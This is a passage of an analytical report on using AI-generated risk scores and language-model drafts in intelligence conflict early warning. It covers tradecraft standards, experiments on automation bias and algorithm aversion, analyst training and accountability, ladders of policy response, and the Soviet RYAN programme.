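| Make accurate judgements | A forecast that testers can check | A recorded estimate that they can also check |
| Use effective visuals | A map or graph | The date and the base rate |

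The directive applies to the finished product, so an analyst who uses a score can still meet it by supplying the right-hand column. The question is harder when a language model also drafts the argument. McMahon works out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards, those on separating information from judgement and on analysing alternatives. It would need to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark exact quotations and separate description from interpretation. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and should cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests an attempt to escape surveillance. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion.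 It should also offer a plausible alternative explanation and show why it is weaker.

McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do all this, but the paper only sets out criteria and does not report a test. It also recommends that tools follow principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached its output. This requirement is the hardest for a language model to meet, because its written reasons may not match how it arrived at 25%.

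The paper proposes adding a paragraph to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The requirement to explain is sensible. The word "independent" needs more care, because an analyst who sets aside a well-tested score to stay independent will often do worse. The wording makes most sense if analysts form their own view first and then use the score to revise it, for reasons they can give. The proposal also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a score from an ordinary statistical model, which readers can misunderstand just as easily.

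ODNI's AI directive, which came seven months later, requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet Directive 203 and the sourcing rules, and to keep data traceable as far as practicable. This partly addresses McMahon's concern that analysts may not know that AI processed their material before it reached them. Analysts can't disclose an earlier office's use of an AI tool if that office didn't record it.

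The debate is now about how far the standards themselves should change. Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal, argues that the intelligence community risks becoming obsolete unless it radically changes its processes. The Cipher Brief also calls for modernising the standards, but while reaffirming their core principles. Speed is a good reason to automate document searches and citation formatting, but a weaker reason to relax the rules on assumptions and alternatives. A language model can produce a confident page of analysis in seconds, and a reader has no way to find its weak points unless the assumptions and alternatives are set out.

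Agencies also have no settled way to verify that AI-written work complies with tradecraft standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* poses this as a research question on behalf of a US Air Force intelligence staff, who want to know whether they can trust summaries from language models that look up documents before writing. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will compare drafts with these standards. However, software can check that a draft contains a paragraph on alternatives more easily than it can judge whether the alternative deserves attention, and a draft that meets every standard can still be wrong.

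A practical check follows from McMahon's example of the mistaken driver. Before relying on a drafting tool, reviewers can give it the file on country X with one important fact changed. If the cable now states that the army cancelled leave to provide security for a football tournament, the probability in the draft should fall and the argument should change accordingly. If the tool cites the new cable but produces the same warning, its judgement was not based on the sources it cited.

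## Training analysts to challenge the system

An agency can test its analysts by giving them material with a known fault and seeing whether they notice it. Automation bias leads analysts to accept risk scores that are wrong, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, leads them to discard scores that are right. Training has to reduce both, because an analyst who only becomes more suspicious will catch more faulty scores but also reject more sound ones.

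### Why analysts accept or reject too much

Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two Patriot air-defence accidents that killed three people in 2003. Faults in the system's tracking and identification software contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

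Heavy workloads and time pressure encourage analysts to accept a score without checking it. A system's good record can make them even less likely to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts may therefore be least prepared to catch a fault in their most reliable system. A language model can also present a poorly founded estimate of 25% in five well-organised paragraphs, and a busy reader may trust the number because the text is well written.

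People are more likely to reject a system's advice when they have recently seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) noted that people often choose an inferior human forecast over a superior one from an algorithm. *Understanding algorithm aversion* reports an experiment in which bad advice put people off an automated adviser more than a human one. Early-warning systems often fail visibly. If three alerts in four are false, there is about a 32% chance that four alerts in a row will all be false, even when the system works exactly as tested. A desk officer who has just closed four such files will probably check the fifth less carefully.

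### Experiments on national security tasks

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on these errors in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, and did this for ten pictures. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

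People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since good advice can correct a wrong one. The estimate for people with the most background also depends on few respondents, as only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

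Respondents who were better at the task itself were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This suggests that knowing the country may protect analysts on a warning team from being swayed by AI advice at least as well as knowing about AI does.

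In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Military education may explain the gap, but the civilians took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also volunteers who had not yet served as officers.

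Kahn and colleagues' experiment is useful evidence on automation bias but not on algorithm aversion. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and suggest that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. The figures don't support that suggestion. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so it must include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

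Neither experiment used working professionals, but another compared 70 Americans who worked in national security with 301 members of the public. Participants made forecasts, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The researchers then showed everyone the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and let them revise their estimates. The public gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals largely ignored it from either source, and among participants who received "algorithmic" advice, they ended up less accurate than the public. The evidence is weak because there were only three forecasts, one of them about car sales, but it suggests that experienced analysts may need more help with aversion than with automation bias.

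### Forecasters who use language models

Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 participants six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One version of the model gave advice in the style of a superforecaster, while another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Both versions improved participants' accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with a control group that used a weaker model and received no specific forecasts. Excluding one unusual question, the superforecaster version improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident version by 29%.

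A flawed adviser can evidently still help people on average, perhaps because it provides information they lack. But an average gain doesn't show that people noticed the flaws, because they might also have improved by following both advisers uncritically.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people worked with the model. The main pilot had 78 participants, who were students or other local adults, none recruited as professional forecasters. They worked in teams of three, but each gave individual forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming later grouped those with AI by how they had used it. The errors below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and a person who always answered 50% would score 25.

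| How people worked | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming describes people who used AI to firm up their first guess and did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This casts some doubt on the advice that analysts should write down an estimate before they see the score, because they would also be guessing first and consulting the model second. The advice probably helps only if analysts must then either revise the estimate or explain why not, which makes them take any disagreement with the model seriously.

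Those who reasoned with the model scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see another person's perspective. However, the two most interesting groups had nine people each, and people who were already better forecasters may have chosen the better way of working. Ming calls the results preliminary. In a separate pool of 30 people, Ming replaced the model with one that replied with questions and did not give answers. The share who reasoned with it rose from 21% to 30%, but users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. Such a tool might suit a training course better than a busy office.

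### Explanations and confidence displays

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that oversimplified or very demanding explanations of an AI system's output can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designers often hope that an explanation beside the score will help analysts judge when to trust it. The designs that work best make users engage with the output and check it independently.

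*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI aids that recommend an answer with aids that instead help the user explore rival interpretations. The aids that recommended an answer changed how much evidence people required before reaching a conclusion, while the others left that threshold about where it was without AI. An agency that measures only overall accuracy will miss such a change, because two analysts can be equally accurate even if one is too quick to see a war coming and the other too slow.

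In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), professional crime analysts used a tool for finding crimes committed by the same offender. The tool displayed the features behind each suggestion, and eye-tracking showed that the analysts looked across those features. They valued this transparency but also frequently cross-checked the suggestions with their traditional method of comparing behaviour between crimes. A screen for warning analysts could make such cross-checking easy by showing embassy reporting and the analyst's own last estimate next to the score.

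Statements of confidence affect people too. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether an AI system or a person, had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement. It is a good habit in general, but in the experiment the label carried no information about accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. Responding to such labels protects analysts only to the extent that the labels are honest. A precision figure for similar countries, given with the number of cases it is based on, is harder to fake than the words "high confidence".

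*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found that working cybersecurity analysts often discarded an AI assistant's recommendation when its verdict was uncertain. The assistant investigated security alerts and drafted a report on each, with a verdict and a recommendation. The analysts deleted the recommendation from 24 of the 40 reports with an "uncertain" verdict and from 10 of the 30 with a "malicious" one. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain cases as harmless. These figures don't show how often the analysts were right to disagree with the assistant. They do suggest that analysts will take over a decision when a system reports that it is uncertain, which is a good reason to let systems report uncertainty.

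### When a human change improves a forecast

A serious objection to teaching analysts to challenge a model is that many challenges will make the forecast worse if statistical methods outperform people at warning, as they do at many other tasks. Statistical methods have beaten unaided human judgement in many fields since the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in 1954. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared the two across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and people were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

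Meehl also described the kind of case in which people should overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but someone knows that he broke his leg this morning, which the formula does not take into account. The desk officer had the same kind of information, knowing that the government of country X had paid its soldiers' overdue wages after the model's data ended. People are too quick to believe they have found such an exception, so the analyst has to show both that the fact is true and that the model could not have used it.

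The size of the change matters as well. If the true chance of an event is p and someone states q, the expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Nobody can reduce the second part, which comes from chance. A change therefore improves the expected score only if it brings the forecast closer to p. Lowering a forecast from 25% to 10% improves the expected score if the true risk is below the midpoint, 17.5%, and worsens it if the risk is higher. An analyst can be right that a forecast is too high and still make it less accurate by lowering it too far.

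Business forecasting offers far more data than war does. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff adjusted computer-generated forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them when they had definite information, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff hoped for higher sales. Warning analysts may be inclined to adjust risk estimates upward or downward, depending on whether their office gets more attention from a crisis or more trouble from a false alarm.

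*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews a large retail field experiment in which human input improved forecasts in more stable conditions and over longer horizons. The usual defence of human changes to forecasts, that they help most when conditions are unstable, is therefore not settled.

A second opinion can help an agency decide between an analyst and a model. Under the rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which uses data that include 21,302 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a person and an AI system each give a yes-or-no answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI. If their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

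ha + [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a] × h

An agency could take the majority view of an AI system and two analysts. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the analysts still 70%, the majority is right only 87% of the time, and the agency would do better to use the AI alone. If each is right 70% of the time but they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right only 70% of the time, and adding more analysts who make those mistakes doesn't help.

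Models have long track records in monthly forecasts of continuing conflicts, so analysts should change those scores rarely and for reasons they can document. For new conflicts in quiet countries, neither models nor analysts have much of a record, and the case for human challenge is stronger, but analysts still should not prefer a hunch to the model's score.

### A course in challenging scores

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that the need for AI literacy training is pressing. AI literacy includes skills ranging from prompt writing to statistics. For risk scores, training could focus on four skills, taught in a course of about a week and followed by a short exercise every month.

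Trainees would begin with base rates and calibration. Before reading anything about a country, they would estimate how many of 200 countries will see a new conflict next year, and most would probably guess too many. They would then assign probabilities to a hundred possible events over the coming weeks, such as cabinet dismissals and ceasefires, and compare them with the results. The evidence for this part is good. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, combined training with teamwork and statistical recalibration. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In randomised comparisons that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2016, training that took less than an hour improved accuracy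 by 6% to 11%.

Next, trainees learn to find particular facts in a model's documentation: the exact event it predicts, the last date of the data, the regions where nobody tested the model, the precision for new conflicts and the number of cases behind that figure. The instructor then gives them requests from imaginary ministers, and they have to say which ones they can't answer using the score.

The third skill is structured challenge. Intelligence agencies already teach techniques such as devil's advocacy, where one analyst argues against the draft, and analysis of competing hypotheses, where analysts list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Agencies shouldn't assume that these techniques work. When Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the competing-hypotheses method or not, those who used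 it skipped some of its steps. The method had mixed effects on confirmation bias and may have increased errors. A shorter routine is easier to follow. The trainee writes down the most likely way the score could be wrong, names a fact that would show it, and looks for that fact before doing anything else.

Finally, trainees practise on cases with planted errors. These can be the faults that earlier stages are most likely to miss, such as a news outlet added to the feed, an undated figure from last month, or three cables that repeat one newspaper story. The set also needs correct scores that look suspicious, such as a genuine jump in a country that has been quiet for decades, so that trainees do not learn that objecting is always the safe answer.

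An experiment with 32 US government intelligence analysts shows why the sound cases matter in training. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked the analysts to judge whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, gave them a 30-minute lesson and then showed them 40 more. Half the group saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts had often mistaken for fakes, and the improvement on fakes was too small to distinguish from chance.

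Earlier training on computer-generated faces had the opposite effect, helping people spot nearly 20 percentage points more fakes but making them 5 points worse at recognising real faces. Kamali and colleagues had included real photographs with flaws, such as poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove an image is fake. After the training, the analysts also gave more specific reasons, replacing comments such as "something looks off" with remarks about floating chairs and doors that opened onto nothing.

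Spotting fake images is easier to teach than judging forecasts, because the instructor knows the answer and can reveal it immediately. The second test came straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Kamali and colleagues cite a media-literacy campaign whose benefits faded, which is a reason to repeat the exercise monthly.

Before trainees use the system, instructors should show them a full year of real alerts, including all the false ones. *Training and AI Aversion* describes an experiment in which people trained in a prediction task accepted AI advice slightly more than equally experienced people without the training, but cut their reliance more sharply after seeing the AI do badly. An analyst who already expects three in four alerts to be false has less reason to stop trusting the system after the first one.

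### Scoring the exercise

Suppose an exercise contains 100 scores, and the instructors have planted a fault in 20 of them. Those 20 count as wrong, whatever later happened in the country, and the other 80 count as right. A trainee accepts 15 of the wrong scores and rejects 16 of the right ones.

False-acceptance rate = 15/20 = 75%

False-rejection rate = 16/80 = 20%

The trainee made 31 errors, 11 more than someone who accepted every score would have made. Only five of the trainee's 21 rejections were justified, although rejecting that many scores suggests an active and critical mind. Rejecting 21 scores at random would have caught 4.2 wrong ones on average, so the trainee's effort achieved little more than chance.

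| Trainee | Wrong scores accepted | Right scores rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee in the example | 15 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 31 |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| More suspicious but no more skilled | 8 | 44 | 52 |
| Better at telling them apart | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If the instructors looked only at the wrong scores, they would give full marks to a trainee who rejected everything. That trainee adds nothing, because the agency could get the same result by switching the system off. The suspicious trainee in the fourth row would also appear to have improved greatly, catching twelve wrong scores instead of five, but that trainee also rejected 28 more sound scores.

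Counting both errors equally may be unfair, since accepting a wrong score can do more damage than rejecting a right one. Suppose it does k times as much. The original trainee then does better than accepting everything when 15k + 16 is less than 20k, which means k is above 3.2. Above about 4.3, rejecting everything does better still, so the trainee is useful only in the narrow range between the two. The trainee in the last row does better than both extremes for any k from about 0.3 to 12.7, which is why both error rates have to fall.

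Real faults will usually be rarer than one in five. If only 2% of 1,000 scores were wrong, the original trainee would catch five of the 20 faults and reject 196 sound scores. Some exercises should therefore contain very few faults, or none. Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of ordinary luggage so that screeners who rarely see a real weapon stay alert. An agency could similarly plant an occasional faulty score in live work, if the system reveals that it was planted as soon as the analyst responds and before anyone else can use it.

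### Framing and the loss of skill

All these exercises begin by giving the analyst a score or a draft. In June 2026 the CIA's journal published a broader argument that generative AI influences how analysts think before they have anything definite to reject. Earlier technology mostly changed the material analysts received, for example by providing more satellite images or faster searches. A language model also suggests hypotheses, summarises evidence and proposes ways to approach the problem. Because it can do this at each stage, it may shape a whole line of reasoning even if the analyst checks every conclusion.

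An analyst might ask a model why a country's army is restless and get back unpaid wages, ethnic tension and a rivalry between two generals as possible reasons. The analyst could then investigate all three carefully and never ask whether the army is restless at all. Teaching analysts to check the model's facts wouldn't prevent this mistake.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives some evidence that people can reject a system's answer and still keep most of its account of the problem. Cybersecurity analysts who deleted the assistant's recommendation kept a median of 94% of its draft, compared with 97% for those who accepted it. This may be harmless, since much of the draft could have been routine fact, but an agency that counts overrides wouldn't see it.

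The article in the CIA's journal recommends that agencies mark which parts of an analysis came from AI and record the prompts, require dissent and alternative analysis, and use several models alongside human judgement so that analysts don't all converge on one view. It also recommends AI literacy training and audits that examine when AI contributed to a mistaken assessment. The recommendation to use several models alongside human judgement has some experimental support. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the group's collective accuracy, which can happen when everyone makes the same error.

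The argument is theoretical and includes no test of how often AI changes an analyst's framing, or whether the new framing is worse. It also includes the claim that AI cannot think, based partly on language models' own answers to that question. Those answers are poor evidence because a model's description of itself may be wrong. But the argument about framing doesn't depend on that claim, since a colleague who always spoke first in meetings would have the same effect. As with such a colleague, the remedy is for analysts to write down their own questions first, before opening the tool. An agency can test AI's effect on framing by having two teams frame the same problem, one with AI and one without.

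The risk to junior analysts that the article describes may be the most serious in the long run. Junior analysts learn judgement partly by writing poor drafts and having an experienced colleague criticise them in detail. If a model writes an acceptable draft in seconds, they may never get that practice, yet in ten years they will be the senior staff responsible for catching the model's mistakes. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the material less well and were worse at finding faults in code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Participants who kept thinking the problem through while using AI learned more.

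Agencies can maintain the skill by reserving some work for people. New analysts could write their first few assessments unaided and then compare them with an AI draft of the same case. Everyone could work without the system one day a month, which would also prepare the team for losing a supplier, as happened to users of Claude in 2026. This practice takes time, which will look harder to justify as models improve. But an agency that gives it up can't restore the skill quickly, because it takes years to train an experienced analyst.

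### Rewarding good challenges

Analysts won't use these skills, or their right to reject a score, if challenging the system can only hurt them. An agency should protect analysts who override a score in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. To qualify, the analyst should have recorded the reason before the outcome was known, given evidence that others could check, and not changed the score to please a superior.

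The agency should also make accepting a score take about as much effort as rejecting it. If an analyst can accept a score with one click but must write a page to reject it, the form encourages automation bias. It would be fairer to require one sentence of reasons for either choice, and a longer explanation for large changes and for a random sample of acceptances.

Even when analysts are protected from blame, managers still have to judge their work. Process accountability means checking whether the analyst considered the base rate, looked for contrary evidence and gave sound reasons, while outcome accountability means checking whether the forecast was accurate. Earlier psychological research mostly favoured process accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review found that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't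 know, and that having to answer for results can make them defensive.

Tetlock later found that process and outcome accountability each have advantages. In a study led by Welton Chang (2017), Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters under every kind of accountability did better than those under none. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared more useful knowledge, which improved other people's forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and they shared knowledge better than those who answered for outcomes alone.

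These forecasters were volunteers whose careers didn't depend on the results, and their questions were settled within months. An analyst who covers ten countries, each with a 2% annual chance of a new conflict, will see one about every five years on average, so judging that analyst by new conflicts would mostly reward luck. An agency can apply outcome accountability to short-term questions, where each analyst soon builds up a hundred or more results, and to overrides pooled across an office. For each batch of overrides, it can compare the Brier scores of the original and changed figures, then use the difference to decide where analysts should challenge the model more often and where they should accept its figures. For a single warning about a rare event, managers usually have to judge the reasoning, and they should do so before they know the outcome.

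## Taking political and military decisions on a machine-assisted warning

Once an assessment reaches a minister or commander, the government can fail to act on it, or react so visibly that it makes the danger worse. Inaction is more common, but overreacting to an armed rival could do far more damage.

### Why governments leave good warnings unused

*The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024), the EUISS brief discussed earlier, gives three examples of EU prevention spending that followed the headlines. Before Georgia's war with Russia in 2008, the EU didn't adjust its prevention spending there in response to specific outside warnings, and it increased its efforts only after the war broke out. It made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the crisis of 2012, or in Burkina Faso before 2015. The EU's present warning system wasn't running in 2008 and had barely started in 2012,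 so Georgia and Mali aren't evidence against it. The EU keeps its list of priority countries secret, so outsiders can compare its spending only with public warnings.

Prevention costs money now, while the war it might prevent is uncertain and may come in another minister's term. Current wars compete for the same budget, and Bressan reports that most of what the EU and its members label as prevention spending goes to managing acute crises. Success is also hard to prove, because if no war comes, critics can say none was ever likely.

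False alarms make it harder to persuade ministers to take the next warning seriously. Even if inexpensive precautions are worthwhile on average, a minister who wasn't told in advance that most alerts are false will probably feel misled after the third or fourth false alarm.

Some officials also distrust the source. In a survey that Schvitz and colleagues describe, most policymakers used quantitative data regularly but few used AI tools, because they lacked access or training, or doubted the data. Some decision-makers trusted intelligence from human sources more. Bressan thinks that blaming politicians' lack of will is too easy, since nobody can expect them to act on vague warnings from unclear sources. Politicians also want to know who is fighting, how many people are affected and what would happen if they did not act, none of which a risk score provides. An agency can make a warning harder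 to ignore by attaching a proposed measure, its cost and the last date on which it would still help.

### How the EU links a risk score to a response

The EU has gone further than most governments in connecting warnings to decisions. According to the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023), directors choose up to ten priority countries, then the most senior officials approve the list and notify the EU's delegations, which are its embassies. Departments can add up to five more countries during the year, for example before a dangerous election.

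The analysis depends on the type of danger. A country with a latent risk over the next four years gets an assessment of ten structural fields, from the rule of law to the climate. One with an acute risk or existing violence gets a faster study of the people and causes driving it. The delegation then writes an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term recommendations. Officials monitor the country for two years after its selection. Two years after the plan, the delegation and member states' embassies report on progress.

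This procedure makes it difficult for the EU to forget a warning, but the EU can still easily do little about it. In the Commission's table of responsibilities, the conflict prevention team has to "encourage follow-up", and member states "may propose" action. Nobody has a duty to fund the plan. The delegation that wrote the plan also drafts the report on how well it went. The system produced more than 65 reports between 2020 and 2023, but that figure does not measure whether they helped prevent conflict.

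Bressan recommends adopting a practice from humanitarian agencies, which agree in advance what they will do when a flood or storm forecast reaches a certain level, and set aside the money. Unlike a flood, however, a government may react badly when foreigners start preparing for its collapse. The EU could therefore commit in advance to reserving money and holding a meeting, but leave the choice of measure open. For example, if an assessment put a country's risk above 20%, directors would have to meet within ten days and either spend from the reserved fund or record why they had not.

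### A ladder of responses

Governments can arrange measures on a ladder to match their response to the strength of the warning. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, suggests four questions to ask before acting. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone understands the situation well? The ladder below applies these questions to strategic warning. Its approvals and times are suggestions that each government would need to adapt.

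| Response | Corroboration | Who approves | Time for reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | A check that the data feed is sound | Head of the warning team | Hours |
| Diplomatic contact | An analyst's separate estimate that the risk has risen | Ambassador and head of the regional department | One or two days |
| Contingency planning | A written assessment, even with low confidence | Senior foreign and defence officials | One or two days |
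| Evacuation | Independent evidence of danger to citizens | Foreign minister | One to three days, or hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Visible change in force posture | Independent evidence of both capability and intention, and a written rival explanation | Head of government, after consulting allies | Several days and two meetings, unless an attack looks imminent |

Collecting more information is usually secret and easy to stop. But a rival that notices extra surveillance may see it as preparation for choosing targets, so reconnaissance flights along a border need more senior approval than a request for satellite images.

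Diplomatic contact can settle questions that a model cannot. If the army of country X is restless over unpaid wages, the ambassador can ask the government when it will pay the soldiers. Talks with allies are more delicate, because they may reassure the allies but convince an opponent that a coalition is forming against it. Contingency planning can begin before these conversations, since outsiders need not know about it. It should have an end date so that staff don't keep updating the plan after the danger has passed.

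Evacuation protects people, but it removes embassy staff whose reporting analysts need. It is also highly visible and can alarm a rival. In the 1980s, East German intelligence officers had instructions to watch for Western officials and their families suddenly leaving home, as a possible sign of a coming attack. Governments can reduce this risk by moving families first and publicly explaining why.

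Moving warships or raising the readiness of troops is the hardest step to reverse. Before the second meeting, a small team should write down how the rival government would see the move. The head of government should also decide what to tell the rival about the move's purpose and what conditions would allow the forces to return.

None of these steps should follow automatically from a score. A score gives the chance of an event, but not its cause or whether a particular measure would help. A 30% risk of an invasion and a 30% risk of a civil war call for different responses, and troops that deter the invader might inflame the civil war. If responses were automatic, an adversary could also trigger an evacuation by planting false news stories. Even extra intelligence collection should wait until someone has checked that the score's rise was not caused by a change in a supplier's data feed. An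 agency can still act quickly if it gives staff standing permission to take minor steps once they have made that check.

### RYAN, the Soviet warning programme

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, launched a programme to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and relied on a computer model and reports from officers abroad.

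The main account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. According to the report, the KGB had been running the model since 1979. About 200 employees kept its 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data up to date. The model rated Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. KGB experts considered 60 safe, would have preferred 70 and treated 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the Soviet rating had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received the results every month.

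This number measured relative strength, not the chance of an attack. The KGB assumed that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead. Any Soviet economic decline could therefore look like a growing American threat, even if nobody in Washington was considering an attack. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

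Officers abroad looked for physical signs of war. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) published translated East German files on this part of the programme. In February 1983, the KGB's London office received a telegram with instructions to check the stocks in blood banks and observe the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, some involving watching the White House car park. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, to use an invented figure, officers would see about 15 a month. The files don't appear to rank or weight the indicators, and it is unclear how many would have meant war.

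Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, and Moscow, alarmed by the reports, demanded more. Some senior officials saw the danger. In August 1984 a KGB deputy director spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived", and Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, urged constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis.

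In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Western officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and did nothing. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

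Historians still disagree about how close the danger was. In 1984 American intelligence twice concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The board rejected this as too categorical and wrote that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger". Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also judged that the Soviet fear was genuine. The National Security Archive (2018), an American group that publishes declassified documents, released a speech by Andropov and other records as evidence that senior Soviet figures feared a first strike, though to varying degrees.

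Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Soviet Union and its allies observed the exercise calmly. The East German files partly support this, since East Germany did not begin systematic collection until 1985. They also record Andropov privately telling East Germany's security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The files contain no RYAN report from November 1983, which would have been the most useful evidence.

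The documents are good evidence of fear among Soviet leaders but weak evidence that RYAN brought them close to war. The board found no link between the model and military plans, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. Its description of a working model is hard to reconcile with East German files that mention unsolved software problems. The evidence on how a warning programme can affect its own reporting is stronger, though much of it comes from Gordievsky. Schaefer and colleagues show how hard such a programme is to stop. In September 1987 officers recorded the planned elimination of nuclear missiles under a title about sudden nuclear attack, and they were still filing monthly reports in April 1989.

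### When each side's precautions raise the other's score

Two modern warning systems could feed each other in a similar way. Suppose country A's score for an attack by country B rises by 4 points, and A takes visible precautions. B's system picks these up, and B's score for an attack by A rises by half as much, or 2 points. B takes precautions of its own, which raise A's score by another point, and so on:

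4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8

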